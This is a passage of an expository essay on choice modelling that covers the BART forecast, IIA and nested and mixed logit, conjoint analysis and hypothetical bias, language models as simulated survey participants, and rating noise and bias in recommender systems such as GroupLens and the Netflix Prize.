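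The famous forecast therefore appears to be the second calculation, which Train made after the actual choices were known. Webber writes that before the trains ran, McFadden projected about half of BART's official figure, so there may also have been an earlier forecast. McFadden presents the shares in his lecture and his 2002 article without mentioning the exclusion, but he discusses errors in both. In the article, he writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

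Train looked for the cause of the error and found no significant evidence that people valued a minute of riding, waiting or walking differently for BART than for the bus. But when he fitted a model to the later data, walking to BART was significantly less attractive than its times and costs implied, for reasons the model did not include. The walking times were also suspect. The analysts had taken them from a plan of the 1980 network and removed the bus lines that did not exist yet, but had not lengthened the walks to the remaining stops. Train called his conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the test with better data.

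The full forecast of 12.3% was closer to the official 15% than to the actual figure, so the episode does not show that the logit rule can predict demand for a new railway to within a percentage point. Most of the error came from a guess about how people would see the new option, and a model with a different noise curve would have relied on the same guess. Even an accurate forecast would not have confirmed the logit curve, because errors in the weights, the data and the guess could have cancelled out.

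The model had some success in predicting who would ride. In McFadden's table, the average predicted probability of taking BART was 29% for people who took it and 4% for people who drove alone. A forecast could have got the total right by accident without separating these groups. Most of the predicted BART ridership nevertheless came from people who chose another way to travel, which matters little for planning a railway but would matter a lot for inferring what one commuter wants.

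### Red buses and blue buses

BART was one of several similar alternatives to driving, a situation where Luce's critics expected his rule to fail. Transport economists restated Debreu's objection, using buses instead of recordings. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so that the two options have equal value under the logit rule. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue and changes nothing else. As with the tea and the two identical coffees, the logit rule now gives each option a third of the choices. It therefore predicts that the new paint will reduce driving from 50% to 33%, or to 10% if the buses come in nine colors.

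The mistake is to assume that the noise is independent. A commuter's hidden liking for buses should apply to both colors, but under the logit rule each bus gets its own random draw and the commuter takes the better one. With Gumbel noise, the better of two equally good options is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69, more on average than either alone. In Train's model, cutting ten minutes of walking from every bus commuter's day would add the same amount.

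The nested logit fixes this by letting similar options share part of their noise. If the red and blue buses form one nest, the probability of taking some bus is

$$P(\text{bus})=\frac{\left(e^{v_r/\lambda}+e^{v_b/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}}{\left(e^{v_r/\lambda}+e^{v_b/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}+e^{v_c}},$$

where $v_r$, $v_b$ and $v_c$ are the values of the red bus, the blue bus and the car. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the buses share more of their noise. In the example, all three values are zero, so the formula reduces to $2^\lambda/(2^\lambda+1)$. If $\lambda=1$, the buses share nothing, and two thirds of commuters take one, as under the ordinary logit rule. At $\lambda=0.5$ the figure is 59%, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it returns to 50%.

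McFadden had used a version of this idea in 1970, and Moshe Ben-Akiva soon found the exact formula for including the value of a nest in the choice between nests. But the analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together, and IIA still holds inside each nest. Nesting also can't correct errors unrelated to similarity between options. Train used the BART data to test two models in which people first choose between car and transit and then choose a kind of transit. These models overpredicted transit use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the ordinary logit, so he concluded that the failure of IIA was at most a contributing cause of the error.

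### Letting tastes differ

In a mixed logit, each person follows the logit rule, but the weights differ from person to person. The probability of choosing option $i$ is then an average over the population:

$$P(i)=\int \frac{e^{x_i\cdot\beta}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot\beta}}\,f(\beta)\,d\beta ,$$

where $f$ describes how common each set of weights is. IIA can hold for every person and fail for the population. Suppose half of the commuters favor the car over the red bus by odds of 99 to 1, and the other half favor the bus by the same odds. When the blue bus arrives, the first half still drive 98% of the time and the second half still almost never do. Overall, driving falls only from 50% to 49.3%, because the blue bus takes nearly all its passengers from the red one.

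The extra detail can matter for policy. McFadden describes Train's analysis of 962 fishing trips in Montana, which estimated the damage that copper mining had done to recreational trout fishing. The median angler was almost indifferent to campsites near a river, but in the fitted model 53% of anglers liked them and 47% disliked them, many strongly, so the median described hardly anyone. These results partly reflect Train's assumptions that the taste for campsites followed a bell curve, which always includes positive and negative values, and that the taste for plentiful trout followed a distribution that allows only positive values.

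In 2000, McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. The proof starts with the true model and adds independent Gumbel noise to each option, so little that it rarely changes anyone's ranking. It then replaces each option's value with a polynomial in the observed attributes and in random numbers that stand for the hidden ones. Once those random numbers are fixed, the only noise left is Gumbel, so the choice follows the logit rule. Averaging over the draws of the random numbers gives a mixed logit.

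The theorem gives economists a good reason to use the mixed logit, because choosing it doesn't rule out any random utility model in advance. But the theorem covers the whole family of mixed logits, with polynomials as complicated as necessary, and doesn't establish whether the particular version someone fits is flexible enough. McFadden notes that analysts could in principle calculate the required complexity beforehand but usually lack the quantities needed. He recommends cross-validation, which repeatedly checks the model on data kept out of the fitting.

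The theorem also does not show that people maximize random utility. The models it covers cannot account for a decoy that raises the target's share. The theorem does not solve the identification problem either, since different populations could produce the same choice probabilities.

### Testing the assumption directly

Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a formal test of IIA in 1984. The analyst fits the logit model to the full data, then removes an option, drops everyone who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of weights should differ only by chance. The test statistic is

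$$H=(b_s-b_f)^\top (V_s-V_f)^{-1}(b_s-b_f),$$

where $b_f$ and $b_s$ are the weights from the full and the smaller set of options, and $V_f$ and $V_s$ measure their uncertainty. A large $H$ counts against IIA.

The painted buses show a limitation of this approach. Suppose a town has both colors of bus, and 50% of its commuters drive while 25% take each bus. Drivers outnumber red bus riders by 2 to 1 in the full data, and still do after the analyst drops everyone who took the blue bus. A model with only a fixed value for each option therefore gives the same estimates for driving and the red bus from both data sets. But if the company withdrew the blue bus, the logit rule would be badly wrong in predicting that most of its passengers would switch to driving. Dropping those passengers from the data doesn't show what they would do without their bus, so the test can detect the problem only indirectly,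 through the way choices vary with costs, times and other recorded variables.

Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long evaluated such tests in 2007 on simulated data, where they knew whether IIA held. When IIA was true, the tests often rejected it at the wrong rate, and the size of the error depended on how the explanatory variables were distributed. Cheng and Long concluded that tests based on removing options are unsatisfactory for applied work. Economists had by then been checking their default choice model with a purpose-built test for more than 20 years, but its results were weak evidence of whether IIA held.

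Forecasts of actual changes provide better evidence. Mexico's Progresa program, which paid families to keep their children in school, allowed an unusually good test because the government had introduced it as a randomized experiment. In a 2006 paper, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin modeled parents' decisions about schooling and having children. They fitted the model only to the control group, which had received no payments, and used it to predict how the treatment group would behave. Control families already faced different costs of schooling, because a child at school gives up wages that vary from place to place. A payment for attendance should work much like a cut in those wages.

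Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, judges the forecasts reasonably accurate and gives the work great credit. Unlike the BART comparison, this test had a randomized treatment group, and the forecasts did not have to assume that a new option shared the unmeasured attractions of an old one. Rust, who built a well-known model of choices over time himself, is more cautious about the wider record of such models. He sees few clear cases in which they have measurably improved policy, and adds that researchers can't use the data to choose between competing theories without further assumptions, such as the form of the equations. Todd and Wolpin's success supports their model as a whole, including its assumptions about how parents plan ahead, but does not separately test its assumptions about noise.

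### Stable forecasts from unstable values

Amsterdam opened a new metro line in July 2018 and rerouted many buses and trams around it. Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, fitted a logit model to 382,295 morning journeys from before the change and used it to predict 563,210 journeys made afterward. They also fitted the same model to the later journeys, which showed how well it could have done with hindsight.

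Eight of the eleven weights changed significantly between the two periods, after adjusting for the different amount of noise in each. Some of these changes were small and reached significance because the samples were so large. The weights on time spent in buses and trams, for instance, grew by about a tenth. Other changes were substantial. The metro's unexplained advantage over the bus fell from the equivalent of about nine minutes of metro travel to about four. Passengers may have disliked the new line's deep stations, or different people may have been travelling.

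The old model predicted almost as well as the one fitted afterward, picking the right route for 71.5% of journeys compared with 71.7%. Its predicted shares for each combination of bus, tram and metro were off by 0.3 percentage points on average, and its errors for individual routes were about 5% larger than the later model's. Planners forecasting in advance would have had a harder task, because Dixit and colleagues built the list of available routes for each period from the routes passengers had used. Even so, they found that a model could keep forecasting well while its estimates of what passengers cared about shifted considerably, and they advise caution in reading people's valuations from such estimates.

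The Amsterdam researchers also tested a correction for overlapping routes, related to the fix for the red and blue buses. It made the model fit the earlier data much better but did not clearly improve the forecasts. Giving bus, tram and metro separate weights for travel time helped much more. As with BART, the forecast depended more on how the model described the options than on its assumptions about the noise. A review by Parady and colleagues found that such checks against later behavior are uncommon in transport research.

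### McFadden's doubts

McFadden did not think the consistent consumer described real people accurately. In his lecture, he says the simple logit model works in surprisingly many applications but IIA makes it unsatisfactory as a theory of behavior. In the 2002 article, he goes further, describing people as less consistent, and less relentless in pursuing their own interests, than simple economic theories suggest. He attributes most of this to mistakes of perception. Drivers, for example, pay more attention to a parking charge than to the wear on their cars, though both cost them money.

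Economists often reply that inconsistent people lose money in markets, since a sharp trader could exploit anyone whose preferences run in a circle. McFadden accepts that this happens in some active markets, such as finance, but not everywhere. His more modest defense of the models is that people learn to distrust their perceptions and adopt rules that keep them out of serious trouble, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of judging them by eye. Forecasts that assume self-interest can therefore be roughly right even if nobody calculates the way the theory describes.

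This defends the model's forecasts better than the values inferred from its weights. If drivers overlook wear on their cars, a model fitted to their choices will give wear a low weight and may predict their driving well. An analyst who reads that weight as a preference would conclude that the drivers don't mind paying for repairs.

McFadden drew a lesson from BART about new products. Researchers could not tell from commuters' past choices how those commuters would see a railway they had never used. He came to think that researchers could have forecast demand much better by also asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations.

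## Conjoint analysis in marketing

Marketing researchers were already asking carefully designed hypothetical questions when McFadden's team was forecasting BART. In conjoint analysis, people rank, rate or choose among invented products that differ in several attributes at once. The researcher then infers a value for each attribute from these judgments. Companies use the method to design and price products that are not yet on sale. Paul Green of the Wharton School, who had helped introduce the method, described it in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Green, 1986) as the most widely applied set of techniques for measuring the trade-offs buyers make.

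### From four ratings to a price

Suppose a company is planning a travel mug and wants to know what better insulation and a leakproof lid are worth to customers. It asks one customer to rate four versions out of 10:

| Mug | Stays hot for | Lid | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | Open | $20 | 2 |
| B | 2 hours | Leakproof | $10 | 6 |
| C | 6 hours | Open | $10 | 7 |
| D | 6 hours | Leakproof | $20 | 7 |

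The usual analysis uses the additive rule, in which a product's value is the sum of separate values for its attributes. The six-hour mugs average 7 and the two-hour mugs average 4, so the insulation is worth 3 points. The leakproof mugs average 2 points more than the open ones. The $20 mugs average 2 points less than the $10 ones, so each extra dollar lowers the rating by 0.2 points. Dividing the point values by 0.2 gives $15 for the insulation and $10 for the lid.

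Willingness to pay for a whole product is the highest price at which the customer would still buy it. The calculation therefore needs a value for buying nothing. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, give the most common condition for a purchase as

$$u_{\text{features}}+u(p)\ge u_{\text{nothing}},$$

where $u(p)$ is the value, usually negative, of paying price $p$. If our customer would rather keep the money than buy a mug rated below 6, the most they would pay for an open six-hour mug is $15. It earns 7 points at $10 and loses one more point over the next five dollars.

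These figures depend on the additive rule, which can't be tested with these four ratings. A customer who carries the mug in a bag all day might value having both features at 2 points more than the sum of their separate values. The same ratings then fit perfectly if the insulation alone is worth 2 points, the lid alone is worth 1, and ten extra dollars lower the rating by 3. Upgrading a basic mug with both features would then be worth about $17, compared with $25 under the additive rule. Both explanations fit because the mugs with both features or neither were priced at $20 and the mugs with one feature were not, so researchers can't separate the effect of price from the effect of combining features.

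In *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) object that the vast majority of published conjoint studies used designs with this weakness. They add that wrongly assuming an additive rule can considerably change estimates of willingness to pay.

The rule also assumes that attributes compensate for one another. If the lid is worth $10, a discount of more than $10 should persuade the customer to take an open mug. Someone who keeps a laptop in the same bag might refuse an open mug at any price, which is closer to Tversky's elimination by aspects. An additive model could still predict most of this person's choices by giving the lid a very large value, but the dollar figure would be meaningless because no discount would be enough. Fixed attribute values also rule out the decoy effect.

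### The axioms that marketers left behind

The additive rule began as a hypothesis to test. In 1920, the physicist Norman Campbell distinguished perfect from imperfect measurement by whether a quantity can be physically added, as weights can by placing them together on a scale. Nobody can combine two preferences this way. *Fundamental Measurement* recounts that Luce and the statistician John Tukey concluded in 1964 that measurement does not require a physical operation. In their theory of conjoint measurement, a ranking of combinations is enough if it obeys certain axioms.

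One of these axioms is independence. A customer who prefers a leakproof lid on a two-hour mug must also prefer it on a six-hour mug. Another, double cancellation, applies when each attribute has at least three levels. Imagine that the mugs stay hot for 2, 4 or 6 hours and have an open, flip or screw lid, and write $h$ and $l$ for the values of the two attributes. If a customer's ranking implies

$$h_4+l_{\text{open}}\ge h_2+l_{\text{flip}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_6+l_{\text{flip}}\ge h_4+l_{\text{screw}},$$

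then adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

$$h_6+l_{\text{open}}\ge h_2+l_{\text{screw}} .$$

This customer must therefore rank the six-hour open mug at least as high as the two-hour mug with a screw lid. If they don't, no additive values can reproduce their ranking. If a ranking passes these tests and meets some technical conditions, additive values exist and are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

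Shortly before 1970, according to the Quirk's article *A short history of conjoint analysis*, Green saw that Luce and Tukey's theory might help explain how buyers make complex decisions. He and Vithala Rao brought it into marketing in 1971. But a full test requires ranking every combination, and six attributes with three levels each produce 729 products. Marketers came to use a small fraction of the combinations, as few as 18 in this case. They also replaced rankings with ratings and fitted the values statistically.

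Conjoint analysis in marketing dropped the tests for independence and double cancellation. The mug survey could not have tested either, because no two of its mugs differ in only one attribute and no attribute has three levels. Luce and Tukey had treated additivity as a property that a ranking might or might not have, but the formula used in marketing assumed it.

Besides convenience, researchers had another reason to drop the axioms. The axioms describe exact rankings and make no allowance for error, but real people's rankings generally violate at least one of them, as Louviere and colleagues point out. The theory had no rule for deciding how many violations were too many. A researcher who applied it strictly would have had to reject the additive rule for most customers, including some who had only made a mistake. Psychologists had the same difficulty interpreting violations of transitivity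 and developed statistical tests in response, while most conjoint studies continued to assume additivity.

By 1986, Green could point to hundreds of applications of conjoint analysis, but he still listed model validation and measurement reliability among the areas to be studied. The history in Quirk's, a trade magazine, defends the method by arguing that it works better than others despite its imperfect assumptions. That may be a good reason to choose it over another survey method, but it does not establish that a customer will pay $15 for a mug.

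### Choosing instead of rating

The other source was econometrics. In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth published a method that combined the designed products of conjoint analysis with McFadden's conditional logit. Participants see several products at a time and choose one, often with the option of choosing none. The researcher then fits a logit to these choices, usually still treating each product's value as the sum of the values of its attributes.

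This approach allows for error, which conjoint measurement did not. It also gives the researcher more control than travel surveys did. On real journeys, faster options often cost more, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and money. A designed survey can include fast, cheap trips and slow, expensive ones. *Design and Analysis of Simulated Choice or Allocation Experiments* describes a companion method for transport that also borrowed its statistical theory from econometrics.

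The logit assumes IIA, so a survey that offers the same mug in two colors can have the red bus/blue bus problem. Louviere and Woodworth also said they had limited evidence that the method predicted behavior outside the survey. Even so, the logit became the most frequently used model for such data, according to Haaijer and Wedel's *Conjoint Choice Experiments*.

Most marketers call the method choice-based conjoint analysis. Louviere and colleagues reject the name because, they argue, their method is based on a theory of human choice, whereas conjoint measurement is a theory about sets of numbers. Louviere was defending an approach he had helped to invent, but the distinction is sound. A random utility model predicts how often people will choose something other than their usual option, so data on repeated choices can show that the model is wrong.

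### When noise looks like taste

The logit has a trap for anyone who compares groups of customers. Imagine that a choice survey about the travel mug gives these weights, with buying nothing set to zero:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mug, before its price | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Six hours instead of two | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Leakproof lid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each dollar of price | −0.10 | −0.05 |

Group 2's weights, including its weight on price, are all half as large as Group 1's, so both groups would pay the same $12 for the insulation and $8 for the lid. Because a logit model scales its weights relative to the noise in people's answers, the two groups may have identical tastes, with twice as much noise in Group 2's answers. Its members might have been tired or found the questions confusing.

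Joffre Swait and Louviere proposed a way to handle this problem in 1993. The researcher first fits the logit to each group separately. The next step is to fit a single set of weights to both groups, allowing one multiplier to stretch or shrink all of Group 2's weights together. The test statistic is

$$2\left[(\ell_1+\ell_2)-\ell_{\text{joint}}\right],$$

where each $\ell$ is a log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data. With $K$ weights, the joint model has $K-1$ fewer numbers to adjust. If it fits much worse than the separate models, the groups' tastes differ. If it fits about as well, the researcher can go on to ask whether the multiplier differs from one, which would mean that the groups differ in noise. Skipping the first step and comparing the weights directly would mistake noise for taste.

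The multiplier can still be hard to interpret. A model that assumes everyone in a group has the same tastes also estimates small weights when their tastes differ, so Group 2 might consist of careful people who want different mugs.

Noise cancels out of willingness to pay, because it affects the feature weights and the price weight equally, but it does not cancel out of sales forecasts. With both features and a price of $20, the mug would attract 73% of Group 1 and only 62% of Group 2. According to Selove and Hauser, if people answer a survey more carelessly than they shop, a company will overestimate the noise in their purchases and may design a product too close to its competitors', which leads to a price war. If the company overlooks noise in real purchases, it may make its product too different and give customers less of what they want.

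### Saying and buying

Conjoint analysis also assumes that people would do what they say. But a survey participant can choose the $20 mug without paying $20. The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias.

One remedy is to give the answers consequences. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis*, compared ordinary surveys with surveys in which one of the participant's choices, picked at random, became binding. Because any choice could be the binding one, participants had a reason to take every question seriously. In the first experiment, held in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime, models fitted to potentially binding answers correctly predicted diners' top choice in a held-out task 48% of the time, compared with 26% for models fitted to hypothetical answers. In a second experiment with snacks, which scored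 predictions of the top two choices, the figures were 36% and 16%.

Real consequences therefore improved predictions a great deal, although most were still wrong. Predictions may have improved because participants reported different tastes or because they answered more carefully, and we can't tell which from hit rates alone.

Making every answer binding requires a real version of every product in the survey, which is rarely possible for products still in development. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a method that needs only one real product. The researcher uses the participant's survey answers to estimate what they would pay for that product, then draws a price at random. The participant must buy the product at the drawn price if it is no higher than the estimate, and cannot buy it otherwise.

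The lottery rewards honesty because a person's answers affect whether they buy the product but not what they pay. Someone who values it at $15 but answers as if it were worth $18 might have to buy it for $17. If they answer as if it were worth $12, they might miss a chance to buy it for $13. Ding found that the mechanism predicted purchases of a package built around an iPod substantially better than a standard survey did.

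Schmidt and Bijmolt measured the usual size of hypothetical bias by combining 77 studies, which yielded 115 comparisons of hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product. On average, the hypothetical figure was 21% higher than the real one. In the additive model, this would happen if participants gave price about 17% less weight in hypothetical choices than when paying.

Many marketing researchers expected conjoint analysis to do better than simply asking people what they would pay, since choosing among products resembles shopping. A pricing textbook by Nagle and Müller calls the results of direct questions useless at best. The meta-analysis points the other way. After adjusting for differences between the studies, Schmidt and Bijmolt estimated that indirect methods, mainly conjoint analysis, overstated real willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct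 questions did:

| Product and participants | Direct question | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience goods, general sample | 9% too high | 19% too high |
| Specialty goods, general sample | 28% too high | 40% too high |
| Convenience goods, students only | 2% too low | 7% too high |

This result is less certain than the overall average, because only 30 of the comparisons involved indirect methods and most studies did not test both kinds of question on the same product. But the difference persisted in several versions of the analysis, which is at least enough reason not to presume that conjoint analysis is better. The real payments came largely from auctions and lotteries, which are unlike ordinary shopping.

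The variation in the bias matters as much as its average. If every figure were 21% too high, the products would still be ranked correctly, and a company could recover the true values by dividing by 1.21. But a bias that is larger for specialty goods can make an unusual product look more valuable than an everyday one when the opposite is true.

One explanation Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest for the poor performance of indirect methods is that participants may answer the first question almost arbitrarily and then stay consistent with that answer. A model fitted to some of their choices would then predict the rest well, but its estimate of their willingness to pay could still be wrong, so good predictions would not be enough to validate the estimate.

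### Checks against sales and votes

In 2002, Martin Natter and Markus Feurstein compared forecasts from four commercial choice-based pricing studies, covering 43 products, with about two years of weekly scanner data from shops. Some of their models let tastes differ between people, while a simpler logit gave everyone the same weights. Researchers generally prefer the more flexible models because they predict held-out survey answers better, but in this comparison they predicted actual market shares about as accurately as the simple logit.

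The flexible models predicted better in hold-out validation but not in external validation, possibly because their extra detail described the survey's participants accurately but not the shops' customers. A forecast of market share can also be right when the predictions for individuals are wrong, as with BART's ridership. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that the extra detail helps forecast total sales, but a weaker reason to doubt that customers differ.

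The most favorable comparison with behavior comes from politics, where researchers have adopted conjoint surveys to study voters. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by secret ballot, after sending voters leaflets describing each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked Swiss citizens to judge hypothetical applicants described by the same kinds of attributes, such as country of origin and education. They then compared each attribute's effect in the survey with its effect in the real votes.

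The survey's results matched the real votes well, although seemingly small changes in its design affected its accuracy. The best version showed two applicants side by side. Hainmueller and colleagues report that its estimates were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

This was a demanding test in one respect, because people might hide prejudice in a survey that they express in a secret ballot. It was easy in other respects, because the real voters, like the survey respondents, worked from a short written description, and their decision had no personal consequences for them. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites the theory that intentions match behavior more closely when people run little personal risk and control the outcome. Someone buying a car has much more at stake. The comparison also concerned differences between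 applicants, which a survey can get right while misjudging how many applicants voters will reject overall.

### Language models as survey participants

Some researchers now survey language models instead of people. A company can describe a customer to a model, ask which product that customer would choose, and repeat this hundreds of times at little cost. James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe tried this with GPT-3.5 in *Using GPT for Market Research*, first circulated in 2023. They fitted a choice model to the answers and obtained values for products and features that were comparable to those from surveys of people. Further training on earlier survey data brought the model's answers about new features of a familiar product closer to people's, but it did not bring similar improvements for new product categories or for differences between groups of customers.

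Language models asked to rate their interest in a product from 1 to 5 tend to give an unrealistically narrow range of answers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier et al., 2025) instead lets the models reply in ordinary sentences and assigns scores by comparing each reply with reference statements for the five ratings. The paper tested the method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The method achieved 90% of the reliability with which human surveys reproduce their own results, and it produced a realistic spread of ratings.

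Predicting a particular person's answers is harder. In another 2025 paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues gave language models extensive information about individual members of a US survey panel and asked the models to answer as those people would. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their digital twin's was only about 0.2 on average, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. The personal information helped the models predict how people differed from one another, but did not substantially improve predictions of the population's average answers.

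These studies evaluate the language models mainly by how closely they match human answers, most of which came from surveys. A language model that matched a hypothetical survey perfectly would also reproduce its hypothetical bias, so its simulated customers could overstate what real customers will pay. The choice model fitted to the simulated answers also needs a separate check, because Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in language models.

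## Recommender systems, from star ratings to clicks and watch time

A recommender system tries to predict how much each person will like items they haven't tried. Conjoint researchers write the options and ask the questions, but the engineers who built recommender systems mostly worked with data their users produced. In the 1990s this was mainly ratings, which engineers treated as measurements of liking with some random error. From the late 2000s it was increasingly clicks, purchases and viewing time, which they treated as signs of preference. The first model resembles the theory of mental tests, and the second grew out of information retrieval, the research behind search engines. Engineers began using the logit rule with the second model, but they didn't get it from McFadden's econometrics.

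### A rating as a measurement

In 1994, Usenet, a worldwide collection of electronic bulletin boards, carried more than 100 megabytes of messages a day. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, describe a system that predicted which of these articles each reader would like. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5 according to how much they had liked them. The system then measured how closely each pair of readers had agreed in the past, as a correlation $\rho$ between −1 and 1. Its prediction for reader $K$ was

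$$\hat r_K=\bar r_K+\frac{\sum_J \rho_{KJ}\,(r_J-\bar r_J)}{\sum_J|\rho_{KJ}|},$$

where $J$ runs over the people who have already rated the article and the bars mark each person's average rating. Suppose $K$'s average is 3. A reader who always agrees with $K$ rates an article one point above their own average, and a reader who always disagrees with $K$ rates it two points below theirs. The prediction is $3+(1+2)/2=4.5$.

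The formula adjusts for people who use the scale differently. If two readers have matching tastes, but one gives only scores from 3 to 5 and the other only scores from 1 to 3, a 5 from the first leads to a prediction of 3 for the second. It also works for a reader who thinks 1 is the best score. But it treats every step on a reader's scale as the same amount of liking.

Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995), in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, stated the underlying model more openly. They ran a film recommender by email at Bellcore, a telecommunications research company, and collected about 55,000 ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 from 291 people. They described a rating as a person's true feeling about a film plus a random component, or $r=v+\varepsilon$. Psychologists had long interpreted test scores in the same way, and they had a method for measuring the noise.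 If people rate the same films twice and the random parts are independent, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)} .$$

The best possible prediction of a rating is $v$ itself, and its correlation with the rating is $\sqrt{\rho}$.

Hill and his colleagues asked 100 early users to rate the same films again after six weeks. Of the 22 who did, three had evidently copied their first answers. For the other 19, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.83, which means predictions could reach a correlation of at most 0.91. The recommender's predictions reached 0.62, compared with 0.22 for two nationally known critics.

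Nineteen volunteers are a small sample, and the method treats any rating a person repeats as their true feeling. Someone who gives top marks to every worthy documentary but never finishes one would look perfectly reliable.

### Squared error and the Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix, which then mostly rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, from some 480,000 customers. It judged entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Netflix's system scored 0.9525, and the winning team reached 0.8567 in 2009.

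Many of the leading entries used matrix factorization. This method gives each customer a list of numbers $w_u$ and each film a matching list $h_i$, which can represent things like a taste for comedy and how funny the film is. The predicted rating is the sum of their products, $w_u\cdot h_i$, and the method looks for the numbers that minimize

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}}(r_{ui}-w_u\cdot h_i)^2,$$

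usually with a penalty for very large numbers. Suppose each rating is the person's true liking plus normal noise with the same spread $\sigma$ for everyone. The probability density of a rating is then proportional to $\exp\!\left(-(r_{ui}-w_u\cdot h_i)^2/2\sigma^2\right)$, and its logarithm is the squared error with a minus sign, apart from constants. Minimizing squared error is therefore the same as fitting the Bellcore model by maximum likelihood. Contestants never had to defend this model, because the rules of the competition had already fixed the score.

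Thurstone also assumed normal noise, but he estimated the distance between two objects from how often people disagreed about them. Squared error instead uses the star as the unit of distance, so the step from one star to two counts the same as the step from four to five. The best prediction under squared error is also an average, so a film that half of its viewers love and half hate will get the same three stars as a film that everyone finds mediocre, unless the model can tell the two groups apart.

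The meaning of a star may also have changed over time. In Netflix's data, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6 in early 2004. To explain the jump, Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, considered whether Netflix had become better at matching customers with films or whether changes to its website had altered what people meant by a given number of stars.

### Asking people again

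By the time of the competition, progress in predicting ratings seemed to be slowing. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) found that algorithms performed about equally well once researchers had tuned each one properly. It suggested that the field might be reaching a "magic barrier" set by people's inconsistency in rating, and cited the Bellcore test in support.

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, measured this inconsistency with 118 people who rated 100 films in three separate sessions. The root mean squared difference between two sessions ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on which sessions and ratings they compared. If each session adds independent noise of the same size, the noise in a single rating is that difference divided by $\sqrt2$, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6 stars. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize had a root mean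 squared error of 0.86 stars. Inconsistency on this scale would account for less than half of the winner's squared error, though Netflix's customers may have been noisier than these volunteers.

Noise can still mislead researchers who compare algorithms. In an experiment reported in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same rating, and 15% used three or more different ones. The paper shows that a recommender system that outperforms another on one round of ratings can do worse than it when the same people rate the same items again. *Rate It Again* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2009) found that using repeat ratings of films to reduce the noise made recommendations significantly more accurate.

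Repeating a question doesn't help if something pushes the answers in the same direction each time. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether a recommender's predictions could bias ratings in this way. They asked 212 users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate 40 films each, and showed some of them predictions that were a star too high or too low. People repeated their old rating only about 60% of the time, and the predictions pulled their new ratings up or down. Users noticed that something was wrong with the altered predictions, but this did not fully prevent the effect.

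*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports experiments in which people rated television programs immediately after watching them, and the predicted rating still shifted their answers. This makes it less likely that the film raters above had forgotten the films and were treating the prediction as a reminder. The shift was smaller when the television viewers had reason to think the recommender was unreliable. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that these distorted ratings then go back into the recommender as data. When a system predicts too high a rating for a film, the ratings it collects afterward can therefore make the prediction look accurate.

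### The ratings nobody gave

People also decide which items to rate. A listener might love 10 songs out of 100 and rate eight of them, but rate only nine of the other 90. The listener then loves almost half of the rated songs, but only a tenth of all the songs. A model fitted to the ratings would greatly overestimate how much the listener likes the unrated songs. Hold-out validation would not reveal this, because the held-out ratings come from the same 17 songs.

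In 2007, Benjamin Marlin, Richard Zemel, Sam Roweis and Malcolm Slaney used Yahoo's internet radio service to test whether listeners' opinions of songs affect which ones they rate. They had 5,400 listeners each rate ten songs chosen at random and compared the results with ratings of songs that listeners had picked themselves. The random songs received much lower ratings, and about 65% of the listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. When the researchers added a model of which ratings were likely to be missing, their predictions for the random songs improved significantly.

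In 1994, Resnick and colleagues, who built GroupLens, had already warned that ratings collected under one recommender were a biased sample for judging another, since a different system might have led people to other articles they would have liked. For their next trial, they planned to ask every participant to read and rate the same set of articles. The Netflix Prize instead tested entries only on films that customers had chosen to rate. That is a fair test of how well a system predicts the ratings people volunteer, but a recommender has to choose from all the films, including those a customer would never have rated.

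### From ratings to behavior

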